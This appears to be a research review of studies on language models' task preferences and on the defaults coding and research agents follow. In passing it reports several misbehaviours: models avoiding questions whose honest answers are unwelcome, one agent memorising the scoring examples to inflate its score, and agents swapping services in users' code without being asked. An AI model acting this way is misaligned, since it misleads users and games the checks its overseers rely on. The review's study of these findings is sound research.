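All 20 models also received the same leisure questions, built from pooled essays, so the experiment can't show that a model prefers its own favourite themes. An easy test would be to build one set of questions from Opus's essays and another from GPT's, then check whether each model favours its own set. This would also remove most of the style problem, because both sets would be synthetic. The models' attraction to this kind of question is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

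### Tedious tasks, unwelcome truths and professional work

In the experiment on tedium, each model chose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items. Converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals counted as tedious, while writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms counted as creative. Each model made 900 choices, 150 for each kind of task. Wang and colleagues plotted the probability of choosing the short version against output length, averaged it over the model's usual range of lengths, and compared tedious tasks with creative ones.

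Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure could well be due to chance in such a small group. A general preference for saving tokens can't explain the result, because the comparison holds length roughly constant.

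Models might avoid the long, tedious tasks because they expect to make mistakes. These tasks have right answers, and the prompt told models not to show any working. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99 per cent of the time will get a list of 80 entirely right in 45 per cent of attempts, and a list of 160 in 20 per cent. A long list of metaphors doesn't carry this risk. But more capable models should make fewer mistakes, and they avoided the long lists more, so this explanation works only if they are unusually good at foreseeing errors. Offering models a repetitive task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help test it.

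The 20 models labelled 514 questions on 15 features, and the researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Obscenity had the largest effect, at −463 points. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A high rating for "uncomfortable truth" lowered a question's score by 310 points, so models would choose it in only about one trial in seven against an otherwise equal question with a low rating. All 20 models showed this effect.

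Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. In their view, training has taught models not to flatter people openly, and the same tendency now shows up as avoiding the question. That claim is a little too strong, because these models had to leave one of two questions unanswered. A model that chooses to explain photosynthesis instead of telling someone their business plan is hopeless might still be honest about the plan if asked directly.

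The labels complicate the result further because each model's preferences were compared with its own labels, and whatever makes a model avoid a question may also make it label the question as awkward. The researchers argue that the strength of the effect under a model's own labels supports their interpretation, but this shared cause could equally explain it. The shared cause can't be the whole explanation, since labels agreed by a plurality of the 20 models gave the same general pattern.

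The experiment on professional work is the closest to what agents do. It used GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors. Each model chose one task from each of 720 pairs and began work on it, and the software cut it off after 300 tokens without warning. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services scored highest, while real estate, retail, and finance and insurance had negative scores. Models agreed less about sectors than about categories of question, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for categories.

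A preference for a sector might really be a preference for tasks that a model can start immediately. Some GDPval tasks depend on reference files, but the models had to begin at once and were told the files would arrive later. If real-estate tasks rely on such files more than software tasks do, the ranking would look the same even if the models had no aversion to real estate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could drive the results. Comparing only the tasks that need no files would be a quick test of this explanation.

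They also argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't readily explain them. For example, developers have no obvious reason to reward a dislike of alphabetising. But training can have unintended effects, as it did with the goblins, and the researchers had no base models for comparison. Developers probably didn't intend some of these preferences, but the results don't establish where they came from.

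### What Claude chooses

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025. Claude chose between pairs of synthetic tasks that varied in topic, type, difficulty and likely impact, and carried out the ones it preferred. Some tasks were open-ended, such as "Do anything you like." Others were instructions to do nothing, and their average score served as the zero point. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes an outside test that used the same zero point with Bradley–Terry scores. The zero point shows whether a model prefers a task to doing nothing, which a ranking alone cannot show.

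The strongest result was that Opus 4 disfavoured harmful tasks, 87.2 per cent of which scored below doing nothing, compared with 7.9 per cent of tasks with a positive impact. Opus 4 also preferred free-choice tasks to prescribed ones and had a weak preference for easier tasks. Anthropic suggests that Claude may prefer free-choice tasks because it values autonomy. Claude may instead prefer them because they are easy, since no response can fail an instruction to respond however you wish. Comparing free-choice tasks with equally easy prescribed ones, such as "Write one sentence about rain," would separate these explanations.

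Opus 4 showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task, although its conversations with itself turned to consciousness nearly every time. The topics were broad ones, such as science and the humanities, so averaging could easily have hidden an interest in consciousness. The result is better evidence against a preference for a whole subject area than against a narrower interest.

The April 2026 results compare Claude Mythos Preview's preferences across 3,600 tasks with those of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A language model rated each task on seven dimensions, of which helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the models' choices. The preference for difficult tasks seemed to grow with capability. Opus 4 had leaned slightly toward easy tasks. Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks and was the only model with a significant preference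 for tasks that involve more agency. Difficult tasks in this set also tended to be novel and complex, so Anthropic interprets the pattern as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones.

The models also favoured some subjects over others. Haiku 4.5 leaned toward debugging and mathematical proofs. Mythos Preview's top 20 tasks included ethical dilemmas, invented languages and worlds, and accounts of an AI's own inner states. The interest in inner states matches its conversations with itself, which were mostly about uncertainty over its own experience. This match is suggestive, but it rests on a few tasks at the top of a very long list.

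Anthropic looked more closely at Mythos Preview's preference for inventing languages. The preference was equally strong for constructing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecology, and much weaker when the language task was reduced to a simple vocabulary list. The model's preference was therefore largely for complex, loosely specified work rather than for languages as a topic.

Most rewordings of the question didn't change the ranking much, and the scores they produced had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with one another. When the prompt asked which task was more helpful, the correlation with the usual ranking was only 0.48. In one example, Mythos Preview had to choose between two of Opus 4's highest-rated tasks, designing a cheap water filter and planning an art installation about an animal's sensory world. It picked the installation as "genuinely captivating" while granting that the filter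 was more useful. It often dismissed practical tasks, saying that good resources already exist. An agent that reasoned this way about a loosely worded job could pick the more interesting subtask over the one its user needed. In this example, though, no user had asked for either project, so Mythos Preview had nobody's needs to weigh.

Mythos Preview's choices varied more with the framing of the question when they were hypothetical. Asked whether it would rather have Anthropic improve some aspect of its welfare or save a user a few hours, it chose its welfare 83 per cent of the time when the question came from a welfare team, and 59 per cent when the question was neutral.

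### Preferences as incentives

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked beyond task choice and asked whether a model's preferences affect its advice, its refusals and the quality of its work. They tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers, with reasoning kept to a minimum. To measure preferences, they had each model compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and then rank half of the recipients directly. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

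In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' advice followed their preferences almost exactly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice when they liked the recipients less. The high correlations are not very surprising, since asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation. They still matter to users, who can't tell from the advice that another model would have recommended a different recipient.

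To measure quality of work, the researchers used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no significant difference. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation between preference and accuracy in that model was 0.64. It can be that high despite the tiny effect because averaging thousands of answers for each accuracy figure removes most of the noise.

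Slama and colleagues then gave agents web searches and hacking exercises, tying success to each model's five most or five least preferred recipients. They found no significant differences, but they warn that the test could have missed small effects. Each model made 1,325 attempts per condition at the web searches and 400 at the hacking exercises. If about half of the attempts succeed, samples of this size are large enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 5 percentage points on the web searches and 10 on the hacking exercises, so the test would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

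In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese, because effort visibly matters on these tasks. According to *Do LLMs have desires*, Ackerman's forum post about the study, telling models to try harder improved their work on these tasks but not their scores on standard mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

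Seven models made pairwise choices among outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another. The researchers fitted scores for the outcomes to some of these choices, and the scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the rest. The models then wrote entries for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the prompts. The researchers tested other prompt changes in the same way.

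| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make the greatest effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is consistent with chance (interval 48.7 to 53.6). The other three rows make this null result convincing because they show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The harmful outcomes, such as funding research into ethnically targeted weapons, are especially informative because they appeared in the same place in the same kind of prompt, and the writing got worse.

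Some readers of the post doubted the null result. One suggested that the models were already writing as well as they could. Ackerman answered that the effort instruction easily beat the baseline, so they could have written better, but a preferred outcome brought no improvement. Another reader thought the models could tell that the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that they still reacted to the harmful outcomes and seldom expressed suspicion in their reasoning. Stronger preferences also did not have stronger effects, which counts against the idea that the outcomes were just not attractive enough.

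Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a preference motivates a model. That seems right for this kind of incentive. The forum post adds that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore unlikely to be a safety concern, but this doesn't follow, because a model can do damage through what it chooses as well as through how hard it tries. For example, an agent that decides whose request to handle first can act on a bias even if it writes equally well for everyone.

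### Preferences inside the model and in decisions

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, for what produces their choices between tasks. They used the models' pairwise choices to estimate a score for each of several thousand tasks. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict a task's score from the activations at the end of its description. On tasks not used in training, the predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

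The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations. To test whether this direction influences the model's choices, the researchers added it to the activations at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. Gemma's probability of choosing a task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest subtraction to about 99 per cent with the strongest addition. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

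The same methods produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering may work differently in Qwen's architecture, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The probe may also have found a signal that correlates with Qwen's preferences without causing them. So the evidence for an internal preference that controls choice comes from a single model.

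Besides affecting Gemma's choices between tasks, steering along the direction can override the model's refusals of harmful requests and make it less likely to raise ethical concerns. This doesn't show that preferences normally have these effects, because steering can push activations well beyond their usual values.

The preferences also depend on the role the model plays. When a prompt told Gemma to be evil, its ranking of tasks correlated slightly negatively with the ordinary assistant's, but the assistant's direction still steered its choices. The instruction "you adore cheese" raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and the model's choices changed to match. A preference measured under one system prompt may therefore not hold under another, such as the long prompts that operators usually write for agents.

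A study of medical decisions looks at trade-offs rather than tastes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models patient data and had each one diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked for the probability $p$ that the patient had the disease. If a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed case $c_{FN}$ and a deferral $c_D$, the expected costs of the three actions are

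$$(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad p\,c_{FN},\qquad c_D$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. For a patient with a 30 per cent chance of disease, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model defers. If the penalty for deferring were 0.9, the model should diagnose the disease. From many such decisions, the researchers inferred the penalties that best explain a model's behaviour, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry method to three options. They also asked the models what penalties they used. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of penalties reproduces.

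| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Costs inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |

For three of the models, the inferred costs describe behaviour far better than the model's own account does. For Llama, the advantage is under one point. Some advantage is expected, because the researchers chose the inferred costs to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and a rule of always deferring would reproduce those decisions without weighing much of a trade-off.

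Telling a model which costs to use worked only partly. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short of the target and some went past it. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. Adding a probability to the prompt, without mentioning costs, made the models defer less. An operator who writes an agent's priorities into its instructions should therefore check its decisions rather than rely on its description of them.

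### Where the studies disagree

Gilg and colleagues start from the view that preferences underlie much of what models do, while Zhou and Ackerman found that preferences made no difference to the quality of writing. Their experiments are compatible because Gilg and colleagues studied which task a model picks, and Zhou and Ackerman studied how well it does an assigned task. For example, a model might always choose philosophy over spreadsheets, but a sponsor's promise to save elephants might not lead it to build a better spreadsheet.

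The findings of the two incentive studies also conflict less than they appear to. Slama and colleagues found small effects on accuracy in some models, while Zhou and Ackerman found no effect on writing. But a gain of half a percentage point on thousands of reading questions is far too small to show up in a few thousand essay comparisons.

The conflict over agents is harder to resolve. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation, whereas Slama and colleagues saw no difference in success. Persistence may be the more sensitive measure, because a preference can affect each decision to continue, while success also depends on ability and luck. But *Value Leakage* bases its figures on samples of 50 runs, excluding refusals. If a model refuses more often for recipients it dislikes, the remaining runs are no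 longer a fair comparison.

Preferences don't always carry over from one kind of choice to another either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from direct questions and used them to predict how the models would play the final round of strategic games, where there were no later moves to consider. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models kept for themselves. If preferences can differ between two settings this similar, a model's ranking of tasks may not predict what it will do as an agent halfway through a job.

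An alternative explanation for many task preferences is that models pick tasks they expect to do well. Ackerman raised this in a comment on the forum post, replying to a reader who cited a study in which models' reports of motivation matched their choices. Expected success could explain why models avoid long, error-prone lists and professional tasks with missing files. It fits Mythos Preview's preference for difficult tasks less well, unless the model expects to succeed at those too. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring each model's success rate on every task beforehand and offering only pairs of tasks with equal rates.

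In all the pairwise experiments, the researchers supplied both options, which limits what the results can predict about agents. An agent with a vague instruction has to generate the options itself, and it can't choose a subtask it never generates. A model might rank documentation above testing whenever it is offered both, but still write tests in every project because testing is the option it generates on its own.

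## Defaults inside assigned work

An agent with an assigned goal still has to choose subtasks, methods and tools, and its logs show which ones it tried. Researchers have examined these logs from machine-learning research, data analysis and programming. The agents have habits, which matter most when there is little existing work to build on.

### The first five ideas

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each competition sets a goal, such as detecting toxic comments, and leaves the method open. The agents drafted up to five ideas, then wrote, debugged and improved the code. The researchers collected 11,000 runs and noted which type of method each initial idea used, for example decision trees or a neural network for images. They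 measured variety with Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of ideas that use method $k$. Five ideas with the same method score 0. If three share a method and the other two each have their own, the score is about 1.37, and five different methods score 2.32.

The software around the model greatly affected how varied its first ideas were. When OpenAI's o3 ran in a framework called AIDE, two types of method made up 70 per cent of its first ideas. When the same model ran in another framework, AIRA, it took four types to reach 68 per cent. So an agent's defaults depend on its prompts and memory as well as its model.

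Agents with more varied ideas also won more medals, which depend on how an agent's score compares with human entrants' scores. Better models may know more methods, so the researchers tested the effect of variety with a single model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They changed the prompts, which usually ask for a different approach each time, to ask for similar approaches. This lowered the share of attempts that won a medal by 6.9 percentage points in one version of AIRA and 8.4 in another.

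About half of that fall came from two competitions. The agents that had to propose similar ideas kept trying T5, a language model that they couldn't get working in the time allowed. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to use instead. Variety therefore helped partly by protecting the agents from their own coding failures, and it may matter less for agents that code better. The altered prompts also dropped an instruction to start with a simple idea and make later ones more complex, which could explain some of the fall.

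*FML-bench* (2025) also reports mixed results. Frameworks that explored more widely tended to do better when the model was held fixed, but variety did not determine which model did best within the same framework.

### Whether research ideas are too alike

Unlike an agent in a Kaggle competition, a research agent may have to find its own question. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 language-processing researchers wrote ideas and did blind reviews of ideas from both people and a model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. They rated each idea separately, so the ratings don't measure how varied the ideas are as a group.

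In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared the variety of agents' research ideas with that of human papers. They gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas, using five frameworks and five models. All the frameworks' prompts called for novelty. Within a research area, the average distance between the embeddings of two ideas was 0.554, which is 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 for human papers. The gap appeared in all 12 scientific fields except mathematics. Using several models added little variety, because ideas from different models were still only 0.570 apart.

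That gap is small enough for the difference in format to matter. The agents wrote their proposals to a template, which would make the embeddings more alike even if the ideas were as varied as those in the papers.

Tang and Yang also found that the agents' ideas stayed closer to the five starting papers (0.322) than later human papers did (0.410). This comparison is less fair because a human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited even one of the five, perhaps in passing, while the agent started from all five. It would be fairer to give researchers the same five papers and the same request.

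Sticking close to known work may also make ideas easier to carry out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that the most feasible ideas it measured came from the idea stages of automated research systems. One of these systems, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ideas.

### Habits of method

Agents do not always narrow the range of methods. In an earlier project, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Codex fitted an average of 18 statistical models per attempt, close to the 16 in a sample of human teams, while Claude Code fitted 53. The researchers concluded that Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams' and that Claude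 Code's were more varied.

Each agent still favoured certain methods. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 per cent of its attempts and almost never used logistic regression, while Claude Code used each in 70 per cent. Their estimates nevertheless broadly agreed with the human teams', so favouring a method need not change the result. The user's wording had a much larger effect on the conclusions. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of attempts, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed.

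A habit can also change what an agent is in effect trying to achieve. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading agents worked in identical loops on software for processing recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its program general even when this worsened its score. The other optimised its score as far as it could, even memorising the examples used for scoring. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs, though there were only twelve runs in total across four set-ups. This is close to a bias in goals, because the same instruction led one agent to build a program for new recordings and the other to minimise its score.

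### Staying with an early choice

Runs can also differ because of chance events early on, whose effects the agent then fails to undo. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one optimisation problem. Its best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. They mapped the solutions using a language model's judgments of which were alike, and found that each run mostly stayed within one of five regions, which they call "idea basins". These are not basins in the dynamical sense, because all eight runs had the same starting point.

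The agent's own chat history seems to help keep it there. Across 11 tasks, periodically deleting the history while keeping the files raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55, where 0 is the worst result for each task and 1 is the best. Also running several restarts in parallel and continuing from the best one raised the average to 0.71.

Agents show the same reluctance to change course in more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so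 a shortage of money doesn't explain why they dropped those targets. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Replacing a hard question with an easier one changes the goal itself, but the agents may have done this because of limited ability more than any leaning toward easy questions.

Some agents expand the job instead. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes sixteen agents, all identified as Claude Opus 5, that searched for promising materials. The instructions allowed them to modify the materials' structures but did not require it. Eight agents did so, developed new research questions from it and spent substantial resources on them. Since only half the agents expanded the task this way, it was at most a weak default.

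### Languages and libraries

Programming choices are easier to count. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, an expanded version of *LLMs Love Python*. The models used Python for 90 to 97 per cent of general programming tasks that named no language.

The researchers then picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. They asked each model for "the initial code" 100 times per project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

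The evidence on libraries is weaker. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across 525 Python tasks, and the reference solutions use 34, so the count is weak support for the lack of diversity that Twist and colleagues see in it. The models' use of NumPy, a library for numerical work, is better evidence. It appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which could have encouraged this, although the researchers found similar preferences with less strict wording.

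These models are now old, and agents have a reason to choose differently because they can run the code they write. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), a study of new projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, calls Rust a very good language for coding agents because its automatic checks give them detailed feedback.

### The tools Claude Code installs

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code in four small starter projects. The prompts, such as "i need a database, what should i use", never named a tool. For some tasks Claude Code nearly always made the same choice, picking GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94 per cent of the answers with a clear choice, and Stripe for payments in 91 per cent. It never picked Redux, a well-known library for managing a web page's data, as its main recommendation.

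Claude Code also wrote its own code instead of installing a product in 252 of 2,073 answers, including 69 per cent of the answers about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). Claude Code itself classified the answers, but the researchers checked 50 of these cases by hand and found that it had written its own code in about 80 per cent of them.

Many of the defaults changed between models. The table gives each tool's share of the picks in one project.

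| Choice and project | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma for database access, Next.js | 79% | 40% | 0% |
| Redis for caching, Python | 93% | 46% | 29% |
| Resend for email, Python | 21% | 30% | 50% |
| Tailwind CSS for styling, React | 33% | 67% | 27% |

Each percentage comes from at most 15 answers, but the change from Prisma to its newer rival Drizzle is too large to be luck. Ong and Vikati suggest that newer models pick newer tools because their training data is more recent. That fits the change to Drizzle, but not the results for Python caching, where Opus 4.6 mostly wrote its own code instead of using Redis, or for Tailwind, whose share rose and then fell.

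Rewording the prompt also affected which tool the models chose. Each type of choice had five phrasings, and on average 76 per cent of them led to the same top tool. For the package manager, the program that installs libraries, all three models picked pnpm exactly 60 per cent of the time in both web projects, yet repeated runs of the same prompt agreed in 93 per cent of cases. This would happen if three phrasings nearly always led to pnpm and the other two nearly always led to something else. The 60 per cent would then reflect the researchers' mix of prompts, much as the topic percentages from template-free sampling did.

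### What existing code changes

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents' defaults and then tried to override them. Four agents each added a feature to a small program. The task involved six minor choices, each with two equally correct answers, such as whether to write an identifier as the number 1 or the text "1". When the program had no relevant examples, all four agents had the same default for each choice. When all the existing code used the other answer, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

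That result partly reflects obedience, because the task description included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code. But it didn't specify which code to follow when files disagreed. The agents followed a convention 96 per cent of the time when three examples of it were in files for the same kind of data, and only 4 per cent of the time when the three examples were in files for a neighbouring kind.

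Written rules worked better than examples in the prompt. In a smaller test where all the existing code used the other option, agents wrote working code that used the requested option in 59 of 60 trials with a rule, 38 with an example and none without guidance. A default that a single sentence can reverse is weak, but the user has to know there is a choice to make.

Agents have little chance to follow their defaults when they work on established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to public projects. Only 1.3 per cent added a new library to a project's list of dependencies. The agents' code imported 3,988 different external libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow choices in earlier tests. But the changes covered 1,832 projects in four languages, and an agent working on a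 React project imports React because the project already uses it. Much of the variety in newly added libraries came from a few changes that set up entire projects, where agents have the most freedom to choose.

According to earlier research summarised in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), models can favour particular cloud companies and even replace services in a user's existing code without being asked.

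### From a vague request to a finished project

Suppose the secretary of a tennis club gives a coding agent an empty folder and writes, "Make something so members can book courts." A default could decide the outcome at each of these points:

1. The agent either asks a question or starts work. In Ong and Vikati's study, at least 136 of the 2,430 responses asked for more information.
2. It decides what "something" means. A shared calendar might be enough, but a coding agent will probably write a program.
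3. It picks a language and a framework, with no existing code to follow.
4. It picks a database and a way to log in. In the Python project, Claude Code wrote its own login code every time.
5. It adds things nobody mentioned, such as payments, a waiting list, an administrator's page or automated tests.
6. It chooses where to host the site, and so whom the club will pay. Claude Code recommended Vercel for both JavaScript web projects every time, and usually Railway for the Python one.
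7. It decides when the work is finished, and whether that includes instructions for the members.

These choices depend on one another, since picking Python at the third point makes Railway likely at the sixth. Coding agents add libraries as part of a larger plan without asking for approval of each one (*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, 2026), so the secretary may never hear about most of these choices.

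The early choices can also persist after a different model takes over the work. If Sonnet 4.5 had built the site with Prisma, Opus 4.6 would probably keep using Prisma when adding a feature later, even though it never picked Prisma for a new project.

The second and fifth points matter most for the question of goals because they determine what the club gets. They are also the least studied. The software studies recorded which database or language an agent chose when asked for a database or a program, but not whether it would have built one at all if the request had been looser.

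### Telling a bias from a sensible convention

The most common library is often the best choice, because it usually has good documentation and regular bug fixes, and the next programmer will probably know it. A high pick rate is therefore not evidence of a harmful bias. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. A default does harm when the agent sticks to it even though another option would clearly serve the user better.

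To tell the two apart, researchers need to change the requirements so that a different option becomes best, then check whether the agent's choice changes. Twist and colleagues did part of this with their five projects, but relied on general arguments that Python was a poor choice. The missing step is to have the same agent build each project several times with its default and several times with a named alternative, then compare how well the results work.

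Suppose Python scores 90 and Rust 80 on four fifths of projects, while Python scores 50 and Rust 85 on the rest. An agent that always uses Python averages 82, one that always uses Rust averages 81, and one that picks the better language for each project averages 89. Python is the better fixed habit, but it averages 7 points less than picking the better language for each project.

The same agent has to build both versions, because a method that works better for an expert may work worse for the agent. The agents that kept failing with T5 are an example. If an agent writes poor Rust, Python may be the right choice even on a project where an expert would use Rust.

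An easier check is to ask the model which option it recommends. In 33 of the 40 combinations that Twist and colleagues tested, the programming language a model used most was not the one it ranked first for that project. This suggests the default was not a considered judgment, but it doesn't prove the default was wrong. The prompts asked only for initial code, and a programmer might reasonably sketch a trading platform in Python before writing the real one in C++.

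Some choices hardly matter as long as a program is consistent, such as whether to write "project_id" or "projectId". A default for such a choice is useful in a new project and becomes a nuisance only if the agent imposes it on existing code that uses another convention.

Comparing single projects also doesn't reveal the problems that arise when millions of agents make the same reasonable choice. A security flaw in one library would then affect many programs at once, and a better new library would struggle to find users. Twist and colleagues warn that the shared preference could grow stronger as models train on code that earlier models wrote.

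## How to measure the effect of defaults on goals

A default affects an agent's goals only if the agent would have chosen differently without it. To show such an effect, researchers would have to find the themes a model returns to, offer it tasks in which one option fits such a theme, and then change the default and see whether the choices change too. In the closest existing experiment, Wang and colleagues offered models questions built from free essays, but they did not alter any model's defaults.

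### Finding a model's themes

The themes should come from many wordings and formats, because a single format can be very unrepresentative. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's monologues had different themes from its dialogues.

Prompts can be worded differently without producing much variety in a model's answers. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of ten system prompts that would make a model's answers more varied. The ten most differently worded prompts out of 640 candidates did little or no better than ten unselected ones. Their own method, which repeatedly rewrote prompts and kept those that changed the model's responses, scored about one point higher on a five-point scale of variety. So a theme that appears under fifty rewordings of "write anything" may have been tested under only a few conditions that really differ.

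With a hundred possible themes, a few will look unusually common by chance. Researchers can guard against this by using half the wordings to pick the themes and the other half to check them.

### Offering matched options

Suppose a model writes about the sea much more often than other models do. Researchers write 100 loosely worded tasks, each with two possible subjects, one of which involves the sea. In one task, a museum wants a new page for its website, and its notes mention that the site has nothing on the old ferry or the old railway. In another, a teacher wants a quiz on either fish or birds. The agent has to pick a subject and then do the work.

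The two options the model chooses between need to be equally useful, equally difficult and similarly worded. People who don't know the hypothesis can rate usefulness. To measure difficulty, researchers can assign each option to the model and record how often it succeeds. One person should write both options from the same template, so that differences in writing quality don't affect the model's choice.

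A few extra pairs should have an obvious answer, for example because the museum says its visitors keep asking about the railway. If the agent doesn't pick the obvious answer in these pairs, an even split on the others means very little. The instruction to make more effort served the same purpose in Zhou and Ackerman's study of incentives.

Researchers should also run the same tasks without the two suggestions. These runs are harder to interpret, because the options an agent invents won't be matched, but they would show if a model never proposes the railway.

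### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The model sees each of the 100 pairs twice, once in each order, and picks the sea option in 124 of the 200 trials, or 62 per cent. If $p$ is that share and $n$ is the number of trials, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{200}}\approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points, which puts the true rate between roughly 55 and 69 per cent. The log-odds are

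$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{0.62}{0.38}\approx 0.49$$

Log-odds are zero for an even split. They are convenient here because separate influences on a choice, such as its theme and its position in the list, can simply be added together. (If each option appeared in several pairs, Bradley–Terry scores would put all the options on one such scale.)

The 62 per cent is clearly above half, but it doesn't yet show a bias, because the sea options might be slightly better despite the matching. The researchers therefore give the same pairs to a control model that rarely writes about the sea. They also weaken and strengthen the sea theme in the original model and repeat the test.

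| Invented condition | Sea option chosen | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 124 of 200 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Control model | 104 of 200 | 52% | 0.08 |
| Original model, theme weakened | 106 of 200 | 53% | 0.12 |
| Original model, theme strengthened | 142 of 200 | 71% | 0.90 |

The control model's 52 per cent suggests that the pairs were fairly well matched. The 10-point gap between the two models has a standard error of 4.9 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers would need about 380 trials per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size.

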